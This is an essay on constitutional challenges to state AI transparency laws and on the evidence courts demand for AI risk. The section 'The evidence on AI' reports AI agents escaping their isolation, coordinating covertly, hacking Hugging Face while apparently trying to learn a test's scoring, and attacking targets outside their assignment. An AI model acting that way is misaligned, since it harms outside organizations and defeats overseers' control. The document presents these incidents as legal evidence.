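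The other case concerned glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. California requires warnings for chemicals it lists as causing cancer, and it listed glyphosate after an international agency classified it in 2015 as probably carcinogenic. The EPA and several other regulators disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a Ninth Circuit majority held that California could not require the warning. The majority refused to apply *Zauderer* because the scientific dispute kept the message from being purely factual and uncontroversial. It applied intermediate scrutiny instead, and the warning failed. California had offered a longer version that mentioned the disagreement, but the majority thought this still gave too much weight to one side.

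A dispute among scientists can defeat a required warning even when the subject has little to do with morality or elections. Both the glyphosate warning and SB 261 involved contested claims about risk, but the court applied intermediate scrutiny to the first and strict scrutiny to the second. The most plausible explanation is that a product warning is closely tied to the product's sale, while SB 261 required a broad account of a company's future.

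The table arranges the Ninth Circuit's decisions by level of review. All but the drug-price and glyphosate rulings came at the preliminary stage.

| What the company had to describe | Level of review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cell phones and federal radiation guidelines | *Zauderer* | Allowed |
| Drug prices and the reasons for increases | Intermediate | Allowed |
| Its own greenhouse gas emissions | Intermediate | Allowed |
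| Cancer risk from glyphosate | Intermediate | Blocked |
| Other companies' emissions | Strict | Blocked |
| Financial risks from climate change | Strict | Blocked |
| Its moderation of controversial speech | Strict | Blocked |
| Risks to children, including from online content | Strict | Blocked |

California lost every time the court applied strict scrutiny, so the choice of test is very important. However, the features that lead a court to apply strict scrutiny, such as a contested subject, also tend to make a law harder to justify.

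One exception to this pattern is a separate NetChoice lawsuit over a California law on addictive social media feeds. The trial judge blocked a duty to publish usage metrics because he considered it compelled speech, even though the metrics were facts about a company's own service. *Sanchez* came later and carries more authority, but a judge can evidently still block a factual disclosure requirement if he or she does not see what it accomplishes. The dispute has also reached AI, where xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

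### Other circuits and full protection

Two other circuits have applied *Zauderer*, which the Ninth Circuit refused to apply to the reports in *X Corp.* In 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's requirement that large social media platforms publish regular reports on how they moderate content, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld most of Florida's disclosure rules for platforms. The Supreme Court set both judgments aside in *Moody v. NetChoice* for reasons that had little to do with these requirements, so the disagreement is unresolved. Texas's law, unlike the law in *X Corp.*, did not require platforms to report on a list of politically charged categories such as extremism and misinformation.

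The D.C. Circuit has been less willing to uphold disclosure requirements. A federal rule required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company that could not rule this out had to state publicly that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the court struck down the required statement but left the duty to investigate in place. It held that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, and it objected that the phrase made a company confess moral responsibility for a war. Nguyen's remark that no company had to accept blame for its emissions would answer the moral objection, but not the court's narrower reading of *Zauderer*.

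Justice Thomas has taken a more radical position since the 1990s, arguing that commercial speech should receive the same protection as any other speech, at least when it is truthful. He sees no historical or philosophical reason to value commercial speech less, and he distrusts governments that keep people ignorant for their own good. In a 2010 case about advertisements for bankruptcy services, he said he was willing to reconsider *Zauderer*'s lenient treatment of required disclosures.

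His argument is strongest against bans, such as a law that stops a shop from advertising its liquor prices. A required disclosure usually gives customers more information, so the worry about keeping them ignorant applies less easily, although a government can mislead people by choosing which facts a company must emphasize. Full protection would also be very disruptive. A state might have to satisfy strict scrutiny to require an ingredient list, and California would have to satisfy it to require the emissions reports that *Sanchez* allowed. The Supreme Court has never adopted this view, but Bennett's dissent gives it a reason to reconsider how far the lower protection for commercial speech extends.

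## What have the lawsuits against AI laws decided so far?

The lawsuits against AI laws have decided very little so far. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has challenged two state laws. In California, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block a law that requires developers to describe their training data, and xAI's appeal is pending. In Colorado, the legislature replaced the law before any judge ruled on whether it was constitutional. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk. The California case matters more for SB 53 because it concerns how far a state can go in requiring an AI company to describe its own product.

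### The training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content. Unlike the frontier laws, it has no size threshold, and it covers systems released as far back as January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used, covering at least twelve topics.

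The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the topics a developer must cover, most of which call for plain facts. The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets and a rough count of the data points in them. It must also say whether it bought or licensed the data, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and when it collected the data. Two topics call for some explanation: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

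AB 2013 exempts certain systems used for security, aviation or national defense. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and at about the same time posted a limited summary as a precaution.

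### xAI's objections

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made three claims, based on free speech, trade secrets and vagueness.

xAI's speech claim rests on the idea that the First Amendment protects people from being forced to state facts as well as opinions. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they raised went to charity. xAI argued that AB 2013 also forces it to speak against its wishes, and so must survive strict scrutiny.

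xAI also accused California of favoring certain viewpoints. It pointed to the exemptions and to a legislative analysis that said the summaries would help "identify and mitigate biases". Sokhansanj thinks the argument from the exemptions is weak, and he seems to be right, since a model that helps fly an airplane doesn't express a viewpoint that a model for writing poems lacks. The argument about bias is more serious. If California wanted developers to drop data that the state considered biased, it would be trying to change what their models say.

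As a fallback, xAI argued that the law also fails intermediate scrutiny. The company said that few consumers could judge a model from a list of its datasets, and that most care only about how well the model works. xAI already publishes "model cards", which report how its models perform on tests. It thought its competitors would benefit most from the summaries.

xAI also claimed that AB 2013 is too vague. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it could not tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

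### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He first held that the summaries were probably commercial speech. AB 2013 doesn't make anyone advertise, but the Ninth Circuit has allowed states to require disclosures that inform people about a purchase they have made or might make. Bernal reasoned that people choosing among AI models might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data.

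Bernal didn't accept that California was trying to change xAI's outputs. xAI had quoted a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but he traced the phrase to a labor federation that supported the bill. No legislator had said it, and it wasn't in the statute. He wrote that some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically slanted, but that they are entitled to do so.

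That left Bernal to choose between *Zauderer* review and intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But he applied intermediate scrutiny, a harder test for California to meet, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements.

Under the stricter test, Bernal thought xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but had not shown that it was likely to win. He found it hard to believe that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but thought further evidence might show that high-level summaries help little with important decisions, or that California had demanded more than it needed. A state generally can't justify a disclosure by consumer curiosity alone, and it was too early to say whether California had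 a better reason.

xAI could object that Bernal gave the state the benefit of the doubt. Under intermediate scrutiny the government has to justify its law, and the Supreme Court has said that the side with the burden of proof at trial also has it at the injunction stage. On that view, thin evidence about the value of the summaries should have counted against California. The state could reply that xAI first had to show a real burden on its speech, and that it had already posted a summary without revealing anything it considered secret.

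Bernal also found that the law was probably not too vague, because it lists specific topics after the phrase "high-level summary" and xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset" throughout its complaint.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets, and that publishing a trade secret destroys it. AB 2013 offers no compensation for that loss.

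The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the EPA health and safety data, some of which the agency could then disclose. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. But it held that disclosure was a taking only if Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy when it submitted the data, and the answer depended on the date:

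- **Before October 1972:** the pesticide law made no promise of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978:** the law expressly protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosure could be a taking.
- **After September 1978:** the law told companies that the EPA could disclose the data, so a company that submitted them anyway had no claim.

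xAI can make something of these dates. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, and AB 2013 was not introduced until January 2024. The law nevertheless covers Grok-1, which xAI first released in November 2023. The company has a weaker argument about data it gathered for later models, once it knew that the law was coming.

But Monsanto did well in the middle period because the government had made it a promise. California made no such promise to xAI, which relies instead on general state and federal trade-secret statutes. In Monsanto's case, a general law also punished federal officials for leaking trade secrets, but the Court did not think it was enough to protect the earliest data. On the other hand, the Court stressed that Monsanto should have expected disclosure because the government had long regulated pesticides closely. xAI could fairly say that nobody regulated chatbots that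 way in 2023.

*Monsanto* also treated disclosure as part of a bargain in which the company got permission to sell its product. California could argue that xAI accepts a similar bargain by offering Grok in the state, but in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell something as a favor the government can grant in return for something else. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances, whereas *Horne* was about raisins. In defending SB 53, California could argue that frontier models are hazardous, as pesticides are, but a developer would answer that nobody has found its model hazardous.

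xAI's other main precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, and it could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this could reduce health risks. The First Circuit held that the law was an unconstitutional taking. xAI quoted the lead opinion's remark that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it completely destroys a valuable trade secret. Nobody doubted that cigarettes were dangerous. Massachusetts lost partly because it had not shown that publishing the recipes would make smokers safer, and a state could have the same trouble with an AI law even after proving that a model was dangerous.

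*Reilly* used the *Penn Central* test, which weighs the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI argued that forced publication is automatically a taking, without any such balancing, because it takes away an owner's right to keep others out, as a physical invasion of land does.

Neither version of the claim got xAI an injunction, mainly because the company had offered too few specifics. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". In one example from the motion, an unnamed company gains an edge by training a legal model on less obvious sources of court records. The example is plausible, but it doesn't identify a secret that AB 2013 would force xAI to reveal.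 A company can't describe its secret in a public filing without giving it away, but courts can keep such evidence under seal.

The law's vague wording also weakens xAI's trade-secret claim. Sokhansanj points out that if California accepts summaries as general as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will struggle to show that it has to give up anything valuable. The claim would be weaker still against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

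### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and argued in its opening brief that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It again asked for strict scrutiny. In its September reply, it said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered in July that the law requires disclosure of facts that help consumers choose among models. "That is classic commercial speech," he wrote, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The state also argued that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

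Several outside groups supported California. The Knight Institute argued in its brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), for relaxed review of laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. A group of AI researchers answered xAI's point about model cards more directly. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so customers who rely on its scores need to know something about the data. This is a good reason for disclosure in general, but a summary that mentions only "public internet data" would probably not expose the problem.

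The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, nine days after it decided *Sanchez*. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited the court's decisions on drug prices and climate reports. Those decisions favor the state because a summary of training data is mostly a factual account of the company's own product.

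California's lawyer also faced a hard question from Judge Danielle Forrest, who asked where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 raises the question because its twelve topics are only a minimum. If a state can require a company to disclose anything a customer might like to know about a product, the company can withhold very little. xAI (2026) had made the same objection in a March brief to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech "has no limiting principle".

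The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his own court during the appeal, and AB 2013 remains in force.

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the transparency duties in all three frontier laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. The Ninth Circuit might also say very little about the First Amendment, because it could uphold Bernal's order by agreeing that xAI had not yet offered enough evidence.

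### The Colorado case

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over Senate Bill 24-205. The law would have required companies to take care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate unlawfully, to assess the systems' effects, and to have programs for managing their risks. Like the frontier laws, it imposed these duties without a finding that any particular system had caused harm.

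National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists four constitutional grounds for the suit:

- **First Amendment:** xAI argued that it would have to redesign Grok's outputs to match Colorado's view of fairness, which would be compelled speech.
- **Dormant Commerce Clause:** this doctrine limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. It matters to AI developers because they usually offer the same model nationwide.
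- **Due process:** this guarantee is also the basis of xAI's vagueness claim in California.
- **Equal protection:** the Fourteenth Amendment restricts laws that treat people differently by race or sex, or that make companies do so.

xAI's speech claim against Colorado goes further than the one in California, because xAI objected to a duty that could change what its model says. Colorado could have replied that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, which are conduct even when a company uses a chatbot to make them.

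The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on April 24, arguing that the law violated equal protection in two ways. First, the law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, which in the department's view would lead companies to take race and sex into account. Second, it exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. A defender of the law could respond to the first argument that a company can find and remove a faulty criterion, such as a hiring test that doesn't predict performance, without treating any applicant differently because of race.

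Accounts differ on whether the department also objected to the law's disclosure requirements. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that the department's complaint called them compelled speech. But the department's announcement and most other accounts describe an equal protection claim, so it is safer to attribute the speech argument to xAI.

No judge ruled on any of these theories. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement between xAI and Attorney General Weiser. Weiser would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction, and xAI would not have to request the injunction until Colorado had written rules for the law or its replacement. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) notes that both sides had requested the delay. Chung did not find the law unconstitutional, though some headlines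 said that a court had blocked it.

The legislature then replaced the law by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) reports that the new version drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the yearly impact assessments and the risk-management programs. Companies will mainly have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision that went against them. xAI therefore got rid of the duties it disliked most without winning in court, although the governor's working group had proposed narrowing the law before xAI sued.

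The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Colorado scheduled a hearing on its rules for October 26 and that the lawsuit was still pending earlier that month. Once the rules are final, xAI will have 28 days to ask for an injunction and may amend its complaint to challenge the new law.

### The federal government's position

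The federal government first tried to invalidate a state AI law when it intervened in the Colorado case. The intervention followed from Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order to challenge such laws.

In the same order, President Donald Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with his policy, including any that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order leaves open which disclosure duties are unconstitutional. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. His administration may therefore object less to AI disclosure itself than to states requiring it.

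The administration has concentrated on laws about discrimination and bias. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's original law even though the state had already repealed it. The equal protection argument made in Colorado would help little against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because their safety duties have nothing to do with race or sex. To challenge those laws, the Justice Department would need another theory, such as compelled speech or a burden on interstate commerce.

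Press and legal commentary on the two xAI cases mentions no separate lawsuit by the government or a company against any of the three frontier laws, though one may exist. Transformer's discussion of the threat to all three laws covers only the indirect danger from the AB 2013 appeal.

### Facts about data and judgments about danger

SB 53 could still be unconstitutional even if California wins that appeal. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose what data it used, which it can mostly do from its own records. SB 53 requires a judgment about catastrophic risk, which is partly a prediction on which experts disagree. The Ninth Circuit could therefore hold that a list of datasets is commercial speech without deciding whether a forecast about biological weapons is also commercial speech.

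A victory for xAI might not lead courts to strike down SB 53 either. If the court decided that dataset summaries do too little for consumers, California could still argue that it passed SB 53 to protect the public from serious harm, which is a different interest from helping people choose a chatbot. xAI drew a similar distinction in its motion, complaining that AB 2013 "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers" of AI products. California could quote that line if xAI challenged SB 53, though xAI would no doubt reply that it had never conceded that a state could require such warnings before anyone had shown a danger.

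## How much evidence of danger must a legislature have?

A legislature can impose a safety duty without a specific finding of danger, but if the duty burdens speech, the state may still have to show a court that the danger is real. How much evidence it needs depends on the level of review. Under rational-basis review, a plausible guess is enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state needs evidence that makes its prediction reasonable. Under strict scrutiny, it has to prove that an actual problem exists, and uncertainty in the evidence counts against it.

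In late 2026, the states could present a court with much more evidence about AI than they could when they passed their laws. Their evidence is strongest on hacking and weaker on biological weapons. None of it shows a catastrophe of the size the statutes describe, and very little of it shows that a safety report would prevent one.

### Cable television

The leading case on legislative predictions began in 1992, when Congress required most cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable companies would otherwise drop many of these stations, which would then lose viewers and advertising. The companies objected that the law limited their choice of what to show.

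In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on what a station broadcast. It also said that courts must give substantial deference to Congress's predictions. But the evidence was incomplete, so the Court sent the case back, and the two sides spent another 18 months building a record of tens of thousands of pages. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the deferential standard and ruled for the government, two to one.

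The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four. The government had shown that cable companies had the power to drop stations, because only 1 percent of communities had more than one cable system, and a motive to do so, because they competed with broadcasters for advertising. The harm had also begun by the time the law passed. Cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year, and some stations had gone bankrupt.

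The cable companies had good evidence too. In the years without such a rule, only 31 stations had gone off the air, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, and 263 new ones had started broadcasting. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied that even when the evidence conflicts, a court should ask whether Congress reached a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, not whether Congress was right. He added that Congress is "under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs".

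A state defending an AI law would quote that line. *Turner* is also a close match because Congress regulated a whole industry without finding that any particular cable system was about to ruin a particular station. But Congress was predicting more of something that had already happened many times, whereas a state would have to predict an AI catastrophe from tests and much smaller incidents.

### TikTok

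In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a prediction about harm that might never have happened. Congress had passed a law that would effectively ban the video app unless its parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it. The government feared that China would use ByteDance, which has operations there, to collect personal data on TikTok's 170 million American users.

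The government had strong evidence of opportunity and motive. TikTok could read the contact lists of users who gave it access, and according to press reports cited by a House committee, it also collected their locations and private messages. Chinese law required ByteDance to help with intelligence work, and China had spent years gathering data on Americans. Federal officials had negotiated with ByteDance over safeguards before deciding that its offer was inadequate.

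The public record did not establish that China had ever used ByteDance to get American users' data, and TikTok argued that China was unlikely to do so because it had better ways to get the information. The Court held that even if China had not yet done so, Congress had reasonably inferred from substantial evidence that it might. The Court did not rely on the classified evidence the government had also filed.

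The justices required little evidence of danger for a law that could close TikTok, a platform used by half the country. They asked whether TikTok had shown the government's prediction of harm to be unreasonable, and never asked the government how likely the harm was. A column in the ABA Journal links their deference to the national-security setting. The justices also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of the decision and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

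A safety report burdens a developer far less than a ban burdened TikTok. But Congress had evidence about one named company and one foreign government, while a state would have to draw inferences about every developer above a computing threshold.

### Violent video games

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected California's request for *Turner* deference in defending a 2005 law that barred stores from selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that its legislature could predict one from competing psychological studies.

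Justice Antonin Scalia answered that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. California was restricting games because of their content, so strict scrutiny applied. The state had to identify an "actual problem" and bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof" would not suffice.

In any case, most of the studies found only correlations, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete the word "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert, the psychologist Craig Anderson, had conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects. California had not restricted cartoons, which made Scalia doubt that it was really trying to prevent aggression. He also thought the industry's voluntary ratings already achieved much of what the law was meant to do.

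That last point could be a problem for California, which has acknowledged that major developers already publish safety frameworks. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show that the remaining gaps are serious, perhaps by comparing what companies have published with information that emerged later.

Smith and Fallow (2011), two of the industry's lawyers in *Brown*, note that the Court had once required much less evidence. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), it upheld a law against selling sexual magazines to minors even though no study had shown that the magazines harmed minors. The Court asked only for a rational basis because it treated the magazines as unprotected speech when sold to minors. Under that test, California's law would not have failed for lack of proof.

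Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the video-game law was invalid, but only because he found it too vague. He thought legislators may understand the effects of new technology better than judges do, so the Court should be slow to dismiss their views about it. Only Chief Justice John Roberts joined his opinion.

### Aid to terrorist groups

A law based on a prediction can also survive demanding review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld the ban on training terrorist groups. According to Justia, the plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to resolve disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The factual question was whether such peaceful help would promote terrorism.

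Congress had found that these terrorist groups were so tainted by their crimes that any contribution to them assisted those crimes. A State Department official supported that finding in an affidavit, which said that terrorist groups do not keep their charitable work separate from their violence. He also reported that the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people and that the United Nations had closed a refugee camp in Iraq after the PKK took control of it.

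The government did not show that lessons like the plaintiffs' had ever led to an attack. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wanted specific evidence of that kind. Roberts called this a "dangerous requirement" and wrote that in matters of national security, officials must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

States can't easily claim this deference. Roberts gave it to Congress and the State Department because they know more than judges about foreign threats, whereas a state legislature has no diplomats or intelligence officers. The ban also applied only to groups the Secretary of State had individually designated, and a group could challenge its designation in court. Each designation was a specific finding of danger, which the AI laws lack.

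### New claims and commercial speech

The amount of evidence a legislature needs also depends on what it claims. In 2000, the Supreme Court upheld Missouri's limits on campaign contributions, rejecting the argument that the state had too little evidence of corruption. The Court said in *Nixon v Shrink Missouri Gov't Pac* (vLex) that the amount of evidence required "will vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised". Most people would believe without a study that large gifts can corrupt politicians.

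That rule helps the state more with some AI risks than with others. The dangers of hackers and biological weapons are well known. The idea that a model might escape its developer's control is newer, so a court would probably want more evidence of that risk. Missouri kept no legislative history, but when it defended its law, the Court accepted a state senator's affidavit and newspaper reports as part of the evidence. Illinois made no findings in SB 315, but it could offer similar material.

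If a court treats safety reports as commercial speech and applies intermediate scrutiny, *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) becomes important. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting business clients in person because the state had no studies, or even anecdotes, to support it. The Court held that a state cannot rely on "mere speculation or conjecture" and must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce the harm to a material degree. *Edenfield* was about a ban, so a state could argue that a disclosure rule needs less support. If that argument failed, the state would need evidence that safety reports are useful as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

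### The evidence on AI

California's evidence begins with the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. They recommended transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, drawing partly on the history of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking. California therefore had expert advice before it passed SB 53. But the experts did not endorse a particular bill, and the tobacco industry's conduct does not prove that AI companies are hiding anything.

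The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, surveys research and was written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It says several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That uncertainty gave the companies good reason to keep looking for a danger, but it did not establish that one existed. The survey therefore supports a duty to assess risks better than it supports a ban.

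Some developers have since made stronger statements about their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Anthropic wrote in June that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer that has published such statements would find it awkward to tell a court that these dangers are imaginary. Still, each company applied its own threshold to its own model, and neither predicted a catastrophe on the scale the statutes describe.

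The most striking evidence is an attack from July 11 to 13, 2026, in which AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In an August technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which had been taking a test of hacking ability. It had discovered the probable connection on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

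METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The attack proves that AI agents can break into a real company without permission and get around their developer's limits, two of the dangers the statutes describe. It also supports the duty to report incidents, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. But nothing so far suggests that the intrusion caused harm near the statutory thresholds for a catastrophe. Critics could add that SB 53 had been in force for six months and did not prevent the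 attack.

OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The incidents help a state show that the danger is not confined to one company, but they also give challengers an argument, because they happened during safety testing, which the frontier laws encourage. A state could reply that developers should test more carefully and tell others when a test goes wrong.

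The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's models in simulated networks for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. According to The Next Web's account of the institute's September report, an early version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

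These numbers come from an outside evaluator and compare two models directly, so a court might trust them more than a company's description of itself. But the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and no real system was at risk. Astra also carried out the attack more than four times as often as Sol, even though both came from the same developer, which shows that a test of one model reveals little about the next.

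Under *Turner*, that variation would probably not matter much, because Congress did not have to prove that every cable system was a threat. Under strict scrutiny, a developer with a harmless model above the threshold could cite the variation to argue that the law covers too much.

The states have much less evidence that their reports work. In *Sanchez*, California could cite studies of the effect of mandatory emissions reports. It has nothing comparable for AI because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The best available example of a benefit from disclosure is probably the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders know how the agents coordinated because OpenAI and METR published their findings, and other developers can now check for the same weakness. That benefit is plausible, but nobody has measured it. OpenAI's cooperation with METR also suggests that some useful disclosure happens without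 a law specifically requiring it.

### The skeptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is greater than zero. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but someone who gives a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe has no such record, so the number mostly expresses a personal judgment.

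A skeptic could accept everything in the 2026 reports and still hold this view. An agent that breaks into a company has not shut down a power grid, and a model that explains a step in making a pathogen has not produced or released one. People can intervene at many points before such capabilities lead to disaster, sometimes with the help of AI. The evaluators also removed safeguards that ordinary users would face. AI companies may benefit from describing their products as frighteningly powerful, because this impresses investors.

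The skeptics are right that nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from this evidence. Their argument about commercial motives is less convincing, at least for Astra, because OpenAI limited its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers and so gave up possible sales. The whole concern has also been harder to call speculative since July. Whether such incidents could become catastrophic, and how soon, remains uncertain.

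Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence and reduce the uncertainty, so their skepticism is a stronger argument against laws that restrict models than against a duty to study them.

The legal effect of expert disagreement about the danger depends on which test the court applies. Under *Turner*, a legislature may choose between experts who disagree, so a state could win its case even if many researchers thought it was wrong about the science. Under *Brown*, the same disagreement would help the developer.

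### Evidence that arrives after the law

Much of the strongest evidence arrived too late for legislators to consider. Illinois was the last of the three states to act, and Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A state will still want to use the attack as evidence in court.

*Turner* suggests that a court can consider evidence the legislature did not have when it passed the law. Kennedy first examined what Congress had known in 1992 and then turned to evidence from the later litigation. That evidence included new information about earlier events, such as the count of 1,261 dropped stations, and information about events after the law passed. For example, the ten largest cable operators controlled 63 percent of cable systems by 1994, which supported Congress's prediction that their power would grow.

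But Kennedy used the later evidence to confirm a judgment that was already reasonable. He described the main question as whether substantial evidence before Congress supported its conclusion. On a strict reading, the Hugging Face attack could strengthen California's case but would not be enough if the legislature had been guessing in 2025. The Supreme Court is even stricter about laws that classify people by race, and in *Shaw v. Hunt* (1996) it required a legislature to have strong evidence before it acted. A developer facing a law under strict scrutiny might ask a court to apply the same rule to speech.

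If heightened scrutiny applies, a state also can't defend a law with a purpose it invented during the lawsuit. This poses little risk for California, because its findings in SB 53 already mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The 2026 incidents are evidence for a concern it had already stated. The risk is greater for Illinois because its statute doesn't state the legislature's concerns, although the definition of catastrophic risk makes them fairly obvious.

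A legislature could avoid most of this dispute by holding new hearings and reenacting the law with updated findings. That would also be sensible because later evidence can hurt a state as well as help it. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938) that if a law depends on certain facts, a challenger may show that those facts no longer exist. If several years of state-required reports found no serious danger in most covered models, developers could cite those reports to challenge the laws that required them.

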